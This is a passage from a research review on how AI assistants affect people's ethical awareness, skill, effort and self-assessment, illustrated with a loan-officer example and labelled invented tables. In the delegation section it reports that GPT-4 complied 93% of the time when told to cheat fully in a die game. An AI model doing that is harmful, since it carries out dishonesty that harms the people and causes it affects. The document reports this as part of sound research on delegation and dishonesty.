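Even if a loan officer's overrides take effect, the officer won't use one to help an applicant whose problem they never noticed. Suppose a file mentions that the applicant's disabled mother lives in the house that the loan would repair. An officer shows ethical awareness by stopping to think about what a refusal would mean for the mother, rather than reading past the detail.

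### Noticing, judging, intending and acting

In the 1980s, the psychologist James Rest divided moral conduct into four components. He called ethical awareness "moral sensitivity" and put it first. For the loan officer, the components are:

- Noticing: the officer sees that a refusal could harm the applicant's mother.
- Judging: the officer works out whether that harm outweighs the bank's risk and fairness to other applicants.
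- Intending: the officer puts this conclusion ahead of other aims, such as pleasing a manager.
- Acting: the officer enters the override and defends it when somebody objects.

*Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) uses the Ford Pinto to illustrate a failure to notice the moral side of a decision. The car's fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. A recall coordinator at Ford saw evidence that included photographs of a burnt car in which people had died, and he voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's well-being had kept him awake when he began the job, but had faded while he worked there.

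Most research has focused on moral judgement, which according to Jordan explains only about 10% to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour. People who judge moral issues well may still fail to notice them. Among dental students, scores for judgement and noticing correlated at 0.51 in the first year, but at only 0.24 among more advanced students, a correlation that could be due to chance. Rest and his colleagues wrote that the components need not occur in a fixed order. For example, an officer who has already decided to refuse may pay less attention to facts that make refusal uncomfortable.

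Ethical awareness is different from knowing the rules of AI ethics. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) cites evidence that knowledge about ethics has no measurable influence on decisions, and that ethics professors behave no better than other people. A loan officer can pass a course on fair lending and still miss the unfairness in an application. The kind of knowledge may matter, though. In three experiments reported in *Analogical Encoding Fosters Ethical Decision Making* (2020), an exercise that deepened people's understanding of an ethical principle made them more likely to notice a moral issue and to decide ethically.

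Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a 13-item questionnaire with 607 users and checked it with another 259. It measures whether users think an AI shares their values, including whether it seems to understand what matters to them and acts accordingly. A high score doesn't show that users notice the moral side of a decision either, because an officer who overlooks the same applicants as the system could give it one.

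### Asking people how much they notice

The simplest way to measure ethical awareness is to ask people about themselves. In 2008, the management researcher Scott Reynolds published a scale of "moral attentiveness". *The (Un)Happy Moralist?* quotes his definition of the term as the extent to which a person "chronically perceives and considers morality" in daily life. One part of the scale measures perceptual attentiveness, or how much people recognise moral matters in what happens to them. The other measures reflective attentiveness, or how much they consider morality when they decide.

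The two parts of moral attentiveness seem to be distinct. In *Adaptation and validation of the spanish version of the moral attentiveness scale*, Carrascal-Caputto, Galván-Hernández and Benítez Baena found both in answers from 428 people, although the statistical fit was imperfect.

The moral attentiveness scale measures a lasting disposition, so it is a poor way to tell whether an assistant made someone miss a moral issue in a particular decision. *The Influence of Morality-Based Individual Differences and Interpersonal Power* treats moral attentiveness and awareness of a particular situation as separate influences on ethical decisions. People also can't report issues they failed to notice, so someone who overlooks most of them may sincerely claim to see moral questions everywhere.

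### Hiding a moral issue in a case

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a case with moral issues and counting how many they raise. In a 1998 study that Jordan describes, 111 television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and then answered open questions. They believed the study was about opinions on television news. On average, they named 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues the researchers had identified in the reporting and 1.7 of the 6 groups of people affected. They did better on the general features of the story, naming about 5 of 10.

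Two coders agreed on about 98% of the ethical issues, so the scoring was consistent. It is less clear that such tests measure a stable ability, because only four of the 14 tests for adults that Jordan reviews were given to the same people twice, and only two of those gave reasonably similar results. Scores also have no consistent relationship with experience. Some studies found that people with more professional education named more issues, while others found no difference or the reverse.

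Researchers also have to decide what counts as an ethical issue. Many rely on experts or professional codes, which may share the profession's blind spots. If lenders have never considered carers, a loan officer who thinks of the applicant's mother will get no credit on a test based on their code.

A simple count can also reward people for seeing moral issues everywhere. A 1996 test for auditors offers a remedy, because it included versions of each case without the ethical problem. Suppose a bank plants an issue in 10 of 20 test files and asks officers what they would want to discuss about each. These invented results show what a reminder to "think about ethics" might do:

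| | Raises the planted issue | Raises an issue in a file without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reminder | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 40 points |
| After the reminder | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 30 points |

With the reminder, officers raise more than twice as many of the planted issues, but they become no better at telling which files contain one. This comparison is rougher than the one between right and wrong advice, because an officer may find a real issue in a file the researchers considered harmless.

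### How asking about ethics creates awareness

Five of the 14 tests told people that the test was about ethics. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Its 21 participants read a story about an engineer who takes experimental drones to an earthquake. The activity first explained what an ethical issue is, then asked participants at certain points whether they saw an actual or potential ethical concern and, if so, what it was.

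In the first passage, a company that funds the drones keeps reminding the engineer that it is time to use them in real rescues, although the drones still have battery and usability problems. Twenty of the 21 students (95%) said yes when asked whether this raised an ethical concern, and all 20 mentioned safety. Only four (19%) mentioned the pressure from the funder, so most of the students counted as ethically aware by the yes-or-no question did not mention the conflict of interest.

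Asking people about ethics gives them a reason to look for a problem and suggests that there is one. Their answers can't show whether they would have looked for one during ordinary work. Everyone in the study who read the passage was asked about ethics, so the size of this effect is unknown. The wording of a case can also supply the answer. In a later passage, the engineer reminds the team to protect civilians' privacy. Of the nineteen students who saw an ethical side to that passage, ten repeated the point about privacy.

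Asking all participants about ethics is especially risky in experiments with AI. If the assistant made people overlook moral issues, the question may make them notice those issues and so hide the effect. It is safer to start with an open question, such as what participants would want to tell a colleague about the case, and to mention ethics only at the end.

### Inferring what people weigh

Researchers can also infer how much weight people give each consideration from many of their decisions, without asking them. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, did this with 2,140 lay people. Some participants decided whether to detain or release defendants before trial, where the risk of another arrest or a missed court date competes with the defendant's liberty. Others decided on government loans for home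 improvements, where the risk of default competes with helping people on low incomes.

In each setting, half the participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. The researchers wanted to know whether this changed only how risky people thought each case was, or also how much risk mattered to them. Asking the decision-makers to estimate the risk would have made all of them think about it, including those who saw no score. Green and Chen therefore asked a quarter of the participants to predict risk instead of making decisions, and used their average prediction for each case as the "perceived risk". They then fitted this model to the decisions:

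Chance of refusal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × r))

Here r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "refusal" means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan. A higher a means people are more likely to refuse at every level of risk, and a higher b means their decisions depend more strongly on risk. The last two columns give the model's implied chance of refusal.

| | a | b | At 30% perceived risk | At 60% perceived risk |
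|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention, no score | −2.74 | 0.60 | 28% | 70% |
| Detention, score shown | −3.88 | 0.87 | 22% | 79% |
| Loans, no score | −4.15 | 0.60 | 9% | 37% |
| Loans, score shown | −3.41 | 0.65 | 19% | 62% |

In the detention cases, the score made decisions depend more on risk. In the researchers' simulations, this change alone lowered detention rates by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, widening the gap between them by 1.9 points.

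In the loan cases, people who saw the score predicted less risk than people who didn't (24% on average against 39%), but they rejected about as many applicants (23% against 22%). Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only people's predictions. They conclude that the score also made people more cautious, which cancelled the benefit of the lower predictions to applicants.

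Participants who saw the score appeared to give risk more importance in their decisions, but they didn't seem to notice the change. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who did not see the score.

However, perceived risk came from one group of participants and the loan decisions from another, so another explanation is possible. The participants who predicted risk had to state a percentage and earned more for accuracy. Without the score, they may have overstated the percentages because they did not know how often borrowers default. The score would then have corrected their numbers without making applicants seem much safer to the people deciding on loans. Those people would have kept rejecting about the same share of applicants, and the model would have wrongly indicated that the score made them more cautious.

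The detention result has a similar weakness. Without a score, people probably disagree more about how risky each defendant is, so the average prediction is a poorer guide to what any one person thinks. This alone could make decisions in the group without the score seem to depend less on risk.

Even if the weights did change, participants did not necessarily lose ethical awareness. A participant might have thought carefully about a defendant's liberty and still decided that the risk mattered more. Researchers therefore need to know what people considered. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used a promising source, word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. A score may therefore not always change how people weigh a case.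 Researchers could count how often workers in such transcripts mention a family's interests without being asked.

### Conduct when cheating pays

Some researchers directly study acting, the last of Rest's components. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people see a die roll and report the number. They earn as many cents as the number they report, so they can earn more by lying. Each of the 597 participants in the first study had ten rolls. They either reported the numbers themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report for them.

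| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, gave similar results among participants who could choose whether to delegate and did so.

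The drop to 15% partly depends on how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a one-in-seven (14%) chance of being classed as honest. Someone who moved it one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, though they might have seen this as a reasonable compromise between two goals presented on the screen.

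This can't explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, compared with the sixth or so expected if they had picked randomly among the six dishonest settings. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into groups.

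In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to a human or an AI agent. About 25% asked for some cheating in the die game, and participants were not significantly more likely to ask an AI to cheat than a human. In a second game, participants owed a 35% tax on their income, with the money going to the Red Cross. They asked AI agents to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%.

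The agents differed far more in what they did. When told to cheat fully in the die game, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and people 42%. GPT-4 is an early model, so this is weak evidence about today's assistants, but it suggests one way delegation could reduce ethical awareness. A colleague who refuses a dishonest request reminds the person who made it that something is wrong, and people lose that reminder when they delegate to a program that complies.

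Köbis and colleagues think people cheated more with the dial because it let them avoid stating a lie, and so avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. People who want to avoid seeing themselves that way have presumably noticed that lying is wrong, so the cheating alone doesn't show that they missed the moral side of the decision. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers.

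### Moral advice from a chatbot

An assistant can also influence how people judge a moral question they have already noticed. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then gave people one of these answers with one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people. In one version, a switch can divert the tram to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

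The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions. Most people approved of pushing the stranger when the advice favoured it, but most did not when the advice opposed it. The effect was about the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. They could have been right, since advice can change the overall result by persuading a minority. But if participants could discount the advice, their answers about what they would have decided by themselves should have been similar whichever advice they had read. These answers still differed according to the advice, and in three of four comparisons by about as much as the actual judgements did.

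Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people for the experiment but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. This followed their published plan, but people who remember advice may be those it influenced most. Everyone received advice, so there is no comparison with similar people who decided without it. The trolley problem is obviously a moral question, so the study measures whether people notice an influence on their judgement, not whether they notice a moral issue.

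Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended this work in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not influence every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were among the exceptions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but how easily people were influenced was unrelated to their trust in AI. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to find the people most open to moral advice from a chatbot.

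### Why an assistant might weaken or strengthen awareness

None of these experiments counted the moral issues that people noticed with and without an assistant. Irlenbusch's survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026 covers privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and efficiency, but does not include moral awareness as a theme. The existing evidence therefore supports several explanations of how an assistant might affect what people notice, but does not show which is right.

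One explanation is that people shift responsibility to the machine. Psychologists call this a form of moral disengagement, which lets people do something they consider wrong without blaming themselves. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, described by Irlenbusch, participants' choices had real consequences for donations, and they delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to another person. Delegating to a machine may even be a sensible way to avoid blame. In a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues, people received less punishment for a bad result if they had delegated the task to a machine, but delegating to a human did not reduce punishment by a comparable amount.

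Vague instructions offer a different excuse. A manager can tell a system to "reduce losses" without ever saying "refuse carers", even if the system does exactly that. The die game results fit this explanation well, because honesty fell as people had to say less about what the program should do. Both explanations assume that people notice the moral issue, at least at first, but avoid acting on it and perhaps stop thinking about it over time.

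A risk score could affect whether people notice moral issues by drawing their attention to whatever it measures. A loan officer who sees "24% risk of default" in large type has no equivalent figure for what a refusal would do to a family. *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* describes a related theory, that business managers' habits of thinking about business can dominate their habits of moral thinking. Some evidence from medicine is consistent with this. In a 1990 study that Jordan reviews, medical students named more technical issues with each year of training, but the number of ethical issues they named peaked in the second year and fell in the third. The study is only weak evidence here because it compared different students in each year and did not involve AI.

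An assistant might also make people more aware, by pointing out that a refusal would affect the applicant's mother or that this month's refusals all come from one neighbourhood, a pattern that an officer who reads one file at a time could easily miss. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

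In a study of business professionals that Jordan describes, adding words such as "integrity" to a case did not significantly raise moral awareness, but making the consequences more serious did. An assistant may therefore raise moral awareness more by explaining who would be harmed, and how badly, than by adding a general reminder about ethics.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A bank could test these explanations by randomly assigning officers to different versions of its system and giving them all the same files, some with planted moral issues. After each decision, officers would say in their own words what mattered about the case. The bank would wait until the end to ask whether they had considered any ethical issues and how responsible they felt, a question related to their sense of agency.

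| Explanation | Moral issues officers raise, compared with no AI | What should improve their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| They shift responsibility to the AI | About as many | Recording the officer by name as the decision-maker |
| Vague instructions give them cover | About as many | Making them state the exact rule they want the system to follow |
| The score captures their attention | Fewer, especially issues with no score | Showing the harm of a refusal as prominently as the risk |
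| The assistant points issues out | More | Describing who would be affected |

More than one explanation could be true, so the bank should vary these features separately. If adding officers' names changes their decisions but not the issues they raise, responsibility is probably the problem. If officers start mentioning the applicant's family only when the screen gives the harm as much space as the risk, attention is more likely the cause. The bank could also record whether officers opened the page about the family before deciding, since the open question might lead them to think of reasons afterwards.

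When an assistant lists moral issues, studies also need to test whether officers notice issues it missed, because officers may simply repeat the list. Suppose a file contains three issues, and officers working without the assistant find each one 40% of the time, or 1.2 issues on average. The assistant lists two of the three. If officers repeat both but find the third only 15% of the time, they raise 2.15 issues on average. The total is almost 80% higher, but officers are much less likely to notice the issue the assistant missed.

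## Skill, effort and self-knowledge: what remains when the assistant is taken away

Officers who overlook an issue because the assistant left it off its list may notice such issues again as soon as they work without the list, or they may have lost the habit of looking. The bank has to test them without the assistant to find out which.

### Testing people before, during and after

The basic test has three phases. People work alone, then with the assistant, then alone again after a delay. If their scores are A, B and C,

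Help from the assistant = B − A

Change in skill = C − A

We can infer very little about C from B, because an officer who always takes the system's answer would score 80 even if their unaided accuracy fell from 65% to 50%. The final phase should also use new files, because people may remember the old ones. Lee counts both retention and transfer to other cases, tasks or model versions as measures of whether people are ready to work with an AI.

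Even C − A can mislead, because people's skills also change without an AI. These invented scores show why a comparison group matters:

| | Alone, at the start | Alone, six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officers who used the AI | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| Experienced officers who did not | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Trainees who used the AI | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Trainees who did not | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

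The experienced officers lost skill. The trainees gained 8 points, but they would have gained 7 more without the AI. A bank that tested only the AI's users would record the trainees' gain as a success, so it should also test officers who work without the AI. It should choose at random who gets the AI, since officers who volunteer for it may differ from those who don't.

Students have shown a pattern similar to the trainees'. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at mathematics with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in exams. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?* suggests that this happens because people learn from feedback on their errors, and someone who is given the solution makes none.

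### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, which they used only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with examinations on days without AI in the three months after.

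The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, the study was observational, and other things besides the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

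The results on days with the AI make a change in patients more plausible. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, which could explain both figures without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also become worse without it.

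By a rough calculation, the five women among the 19 doctors also account for two-thirds of the total decline. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

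Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience also seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If they are right, the problem is a lapse of attention, which might pass much sooner than a loss of ability.

### Colonoscopies in Norway

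*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of clinicians' skill after using AI, the Polish study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and removed the AI altogether before the last test. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

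| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors, when tested without AI, were still using it on other days, so any loss of skill there may have been temporary.

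The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about 2. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain of 4.4 points mostly reflects who did the examinations. Three doctors with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and the gain nearly vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

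The trial also cannot show whether the AI kept the less experienced doctors from learning. Their average examination in the last phase came about 17 months after their average examination in the first, which is long enough for a beginner to improve. Their detection rates may already have levelled off, as trainees' rates did after their first 300 colonoscopies in an earlier study. Or they may have improved less than they would have without the AI. Finding out would require a comparison group of similar doctors who never used it.

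One study suggests that some doctors learn from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster in unaided examinations, while weaker ones showed no significant change. When the AI marks a growth that a doctor has just missed, the doctor gets immediate feedback, which may help those able to use it. But the improvement over three years could also have other causes.

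Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors start with the AI and others without it, and then they swap. This design has a weakness when the outcome is skill, because whatever doctors learn or lose in the first half stays with them in the second. Comparing two separate groups, both tested without AI after the same delay, would give a clearer answer.

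### When less effort is a gain and when it is a warning

Saving effort is one of the main reasons to use an assistant, so whether a drop in effort is bad depends on which kind of effort people save.

The simplest measure is a workload rating. In NASA's Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, people rate how demanding a task was, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. Such ratings are easy to collect, but an officer who had little work to do because the system organised the file well may give the same rating as one who hardly read it.

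Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 real tasks and rated whether each of six kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than it would have without AI.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling information | 72% | 4% |
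| Understanding and organising it | 79% | 5% |
| Applying it to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating the result | 55% | 16% |

Evaluation stands out because using AI gave some people more to check. One lawyer had to verify the laws that ChatGPT cited because it tended to make things up. Others checked less. One sales representative used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the result.

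People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They reported it less often when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, so a 60% chance would fall to about 43%. People with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking.

Lee and colleagues give four possible meanings of "less effort". People may think as much as before but with better support, hand the thinking to the AI, think less overall, or mistake an easier task for less critical thinking. The researchers saw signs of that mistake in some answers, often when people were satisfied with what the AI had produced. The survey recorded opinions at one moment, mostly from people under 35, and did not test their thinking, so it cannot show whether anyone's ability to think critically had declined.

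Software can record time on task without asking anyone, but time is ambiguous too. In the Norwegian trial, both groups of doctors took longer to inspect the bowel with the AI on. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. Doctors may spend the extra time looking at the AI's markers instead of searching the rest of the screen.

IE University's *The student brain in the age of generative AI* describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which students who relied heavily on a language model remembered less of what they had just written than students who wrote without one.

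A bank could learn more by recording what officers check and whether they find errors planted in test files. Here are two invented officers who report the same drop in workload:

| | Minutes per file | Opens the income documents | Finds planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either officer before the AI | 12 | 95% of files | 8 of 10 |
| Officer F with the AI | 7 | 95% of files | 8 of 10 |
| Officer G with the AI | 7 | 30% of files | 3 of 10 |

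F has probably stopped typing summaries, while G has stopped checking. A rating or a stopwatch alone would not distinguish them.

Even F's saving could cause trouble later. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when machines take over routine work, people still have to handle the exceptions but lose the practice that prepared them to do so. F, too, should therefore take the delayed test without the AI.

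Some people use the assistant to practise. One survey participant studied every correction ChatGPT made to an email and said his later emails needed fewer. Only 13 of the 319 participants mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically.

### Do people know how well they are doing?

People usually judge their ability partly by the work they produce. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI weakens this connection, because a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's while part of the competence is in the system. To measure self-knowledge, researchers ask people to estimate their own score:

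Overestimation = estimated score − actual score

This resembles the trust gap, except that the estimate concerns the person's own results instead of the system's.

Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had got right, how many the AI would have got right alone, and how many they would have got right without it. The researchers also ran the AI alone 100 times, and had scores from an earlier study in which 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI.

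| Correct answers out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with the AI | 16.5 | 13.0 | +3.5 |
| AI alone | 17.7 | 13.7 | +4.1 |
| Participant without the AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (the earlier group) | +2.2 |

Fernandes and colleagues stress the overestimation of 3.5 points. The other rows suggest that much of it comes from misplaced trust in the AI. Participants thought the AI would get 17.7 questions right, so they had reason to expect a high score with its help. A few people evidently gave impossible answers above 20, which may have inflated that estimate slightly. Participants also seem to have overestimated what they could do alone, though this comparison uses other people's scores.

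The distinction matters because the bank can show officers who misjudge the system the system's record, but officers who misjudge themselves need to see their own results without it. The error also depends on the model. Current models are far better than GPT-4o, and if one got 19 questions right, people who copied its answers and estimated their score at 16.5 would be underestimating it.

Participants also had trouble telling which of their answers were right. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC was 0.62, not far above chance. The overall pattern was the same in a second experiment with 452 people, in which the researchers paid for accurate self-assessment and added a group without AI.

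Psychologists have long reported that the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, which they call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found no such effect among the AI users once they modelled general bias and random error, although it was present in the earlier group. The lowest-scoring AI users did overestimate by more than the highest-scoring, 4.5 points compared with 1.7, but average estimates differed little between the groups, from 15.3 to 17.7. When nearly everyone guesses about 17, those with the lowest scores will overestimate most.

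A test is a better measure of how much people have learned than their own estimate. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) warns that reading a fluent answer feels like understanding, so students may give high ratings to the features that spare them the work of learning.

### Which instruments test performance

Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher "AI literacy" judged their own performance less accurately. The correlation between technical understanding of AI and overestimation was 0.21. But they measured that understanding with SNAIL, a questionnaire on which people rate themselves. People who rate their knowledge generously may also estimate their scores generously, so the result doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes people overconfident.

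Verí's review sorts instruments by this difference. Its table has 20 entries, of which 11 rely only on what people report about themselves. Here are some examples of each kind:

| Instrument | What people do | Tests performance? |
|---|---|---|
| AICOS-S | Answer 12 questions about AI that have right answers | Yes |
| GLAT | Answer 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI | Yes |
| Assessment in a US Navy robotics course | Work through a scenario based on the job | Yes |
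| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | Report how they verify and reflect on AI output | No, but scores predicted accuracy in a fact-checking task |
| SNAIL, MAILS | Rate their own knowledge and skills | No |
| Generative AI Reliance scale | Describe how they used the AI on a task they just did | No |

Verí combined three studies that measured both self-ratings and test scores and found almost no correlation between them (0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156). The evidence is narrow, because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, MAILS. Still, a bank that used self-ratings to choose which officers supervise its AI might do little better than choosing at random.

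The tests seem more useful than self-reports, since GLAT scores predicted how well people did on tasks with generative AI better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did. Self-reports are still the right way to measure how confident people feel, and the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale suggests that questions about specific habits can also predict behaviour.

Verí found no validated test that covers all the skills a person needs to supervise an AI agent that acts through other software, such as limiting its permissions, noticing when its plan no longer fits and checking that it did what it reported. The knowledge tests cover AI rather than lending, so a loan officer could answer all 12 AICOS-S questions correctly and still be unable to assess an application when the system is down. To test that ability, the bank would have to write its own test from old loans whose outcomes it knows.

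## When the outcomes conflict, and how to choose among them

A bank that measured all these outcomes could find that a change to its system improves one and worsens another. If officers have to give their own answer before they see the recommendation, they may accept bad advice less often but also take longer over each file and like the system less. The bank then has to decide which outcomes matter more.

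### Making people think first

The best-known conflict comes from cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to either click to see them, answer first or wait 30 seconds. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove.

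| | No AI | Ordinary versions | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals: right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong: right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got wrong: the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but accuracy across all meals hardly changed. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing seems to have made people miss some good advice too, which roughly cancelled the gain from following less bad advice.

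The evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most is weaker than the experiment's reputation suggests. People rated the forcing versions as more complex, but average trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly. People who trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong, but this could happen with any design, because people who trust an AI more follow more of its wrong advice.

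The conflict is clearer among the half of participants who most enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement in 11% of meals with forcing and 2% without. But they trusted and liked the forcing versions significantly less. The other half gained less and rated both versions about the same. A designer who chose based on satisfaction would therefore have removed forcing for the people it helped most.

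### Accuracy now or skill later

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to choose the type of help according to the outcome they wanted. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, a program could show no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button for requesting both. It had learned from the answers of 142 earlier participants which choice led to the highest reward:

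Reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is defined the same way for a later question on the same topic that the person answers without help. With λ = 0 only immediate accuracy counts, and with λ = 1 only learning does.

The researchers tested the program on 316 people and then on 964. In both experiments, people got more answers right when the program chose their help for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with the chosen help, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

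Choosing the help to improve learning was much less successful. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more when the program aimed to improve learning than when it aimed to improve accuracy, but the others did not. In the larger second experiment, neither group showed a difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21.

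In the second experiment, the outcomes did conflict when people always saw an explanation alone. Those low in need for cognition learned more than people who also saw recommendations, but they over-relied on the AI more. The explanations were true even when they favoured the wrong exercises, so a participant could learn a fact and still be misled by it. For example, an explanation might describe running as intense when the person wanted flexibility.

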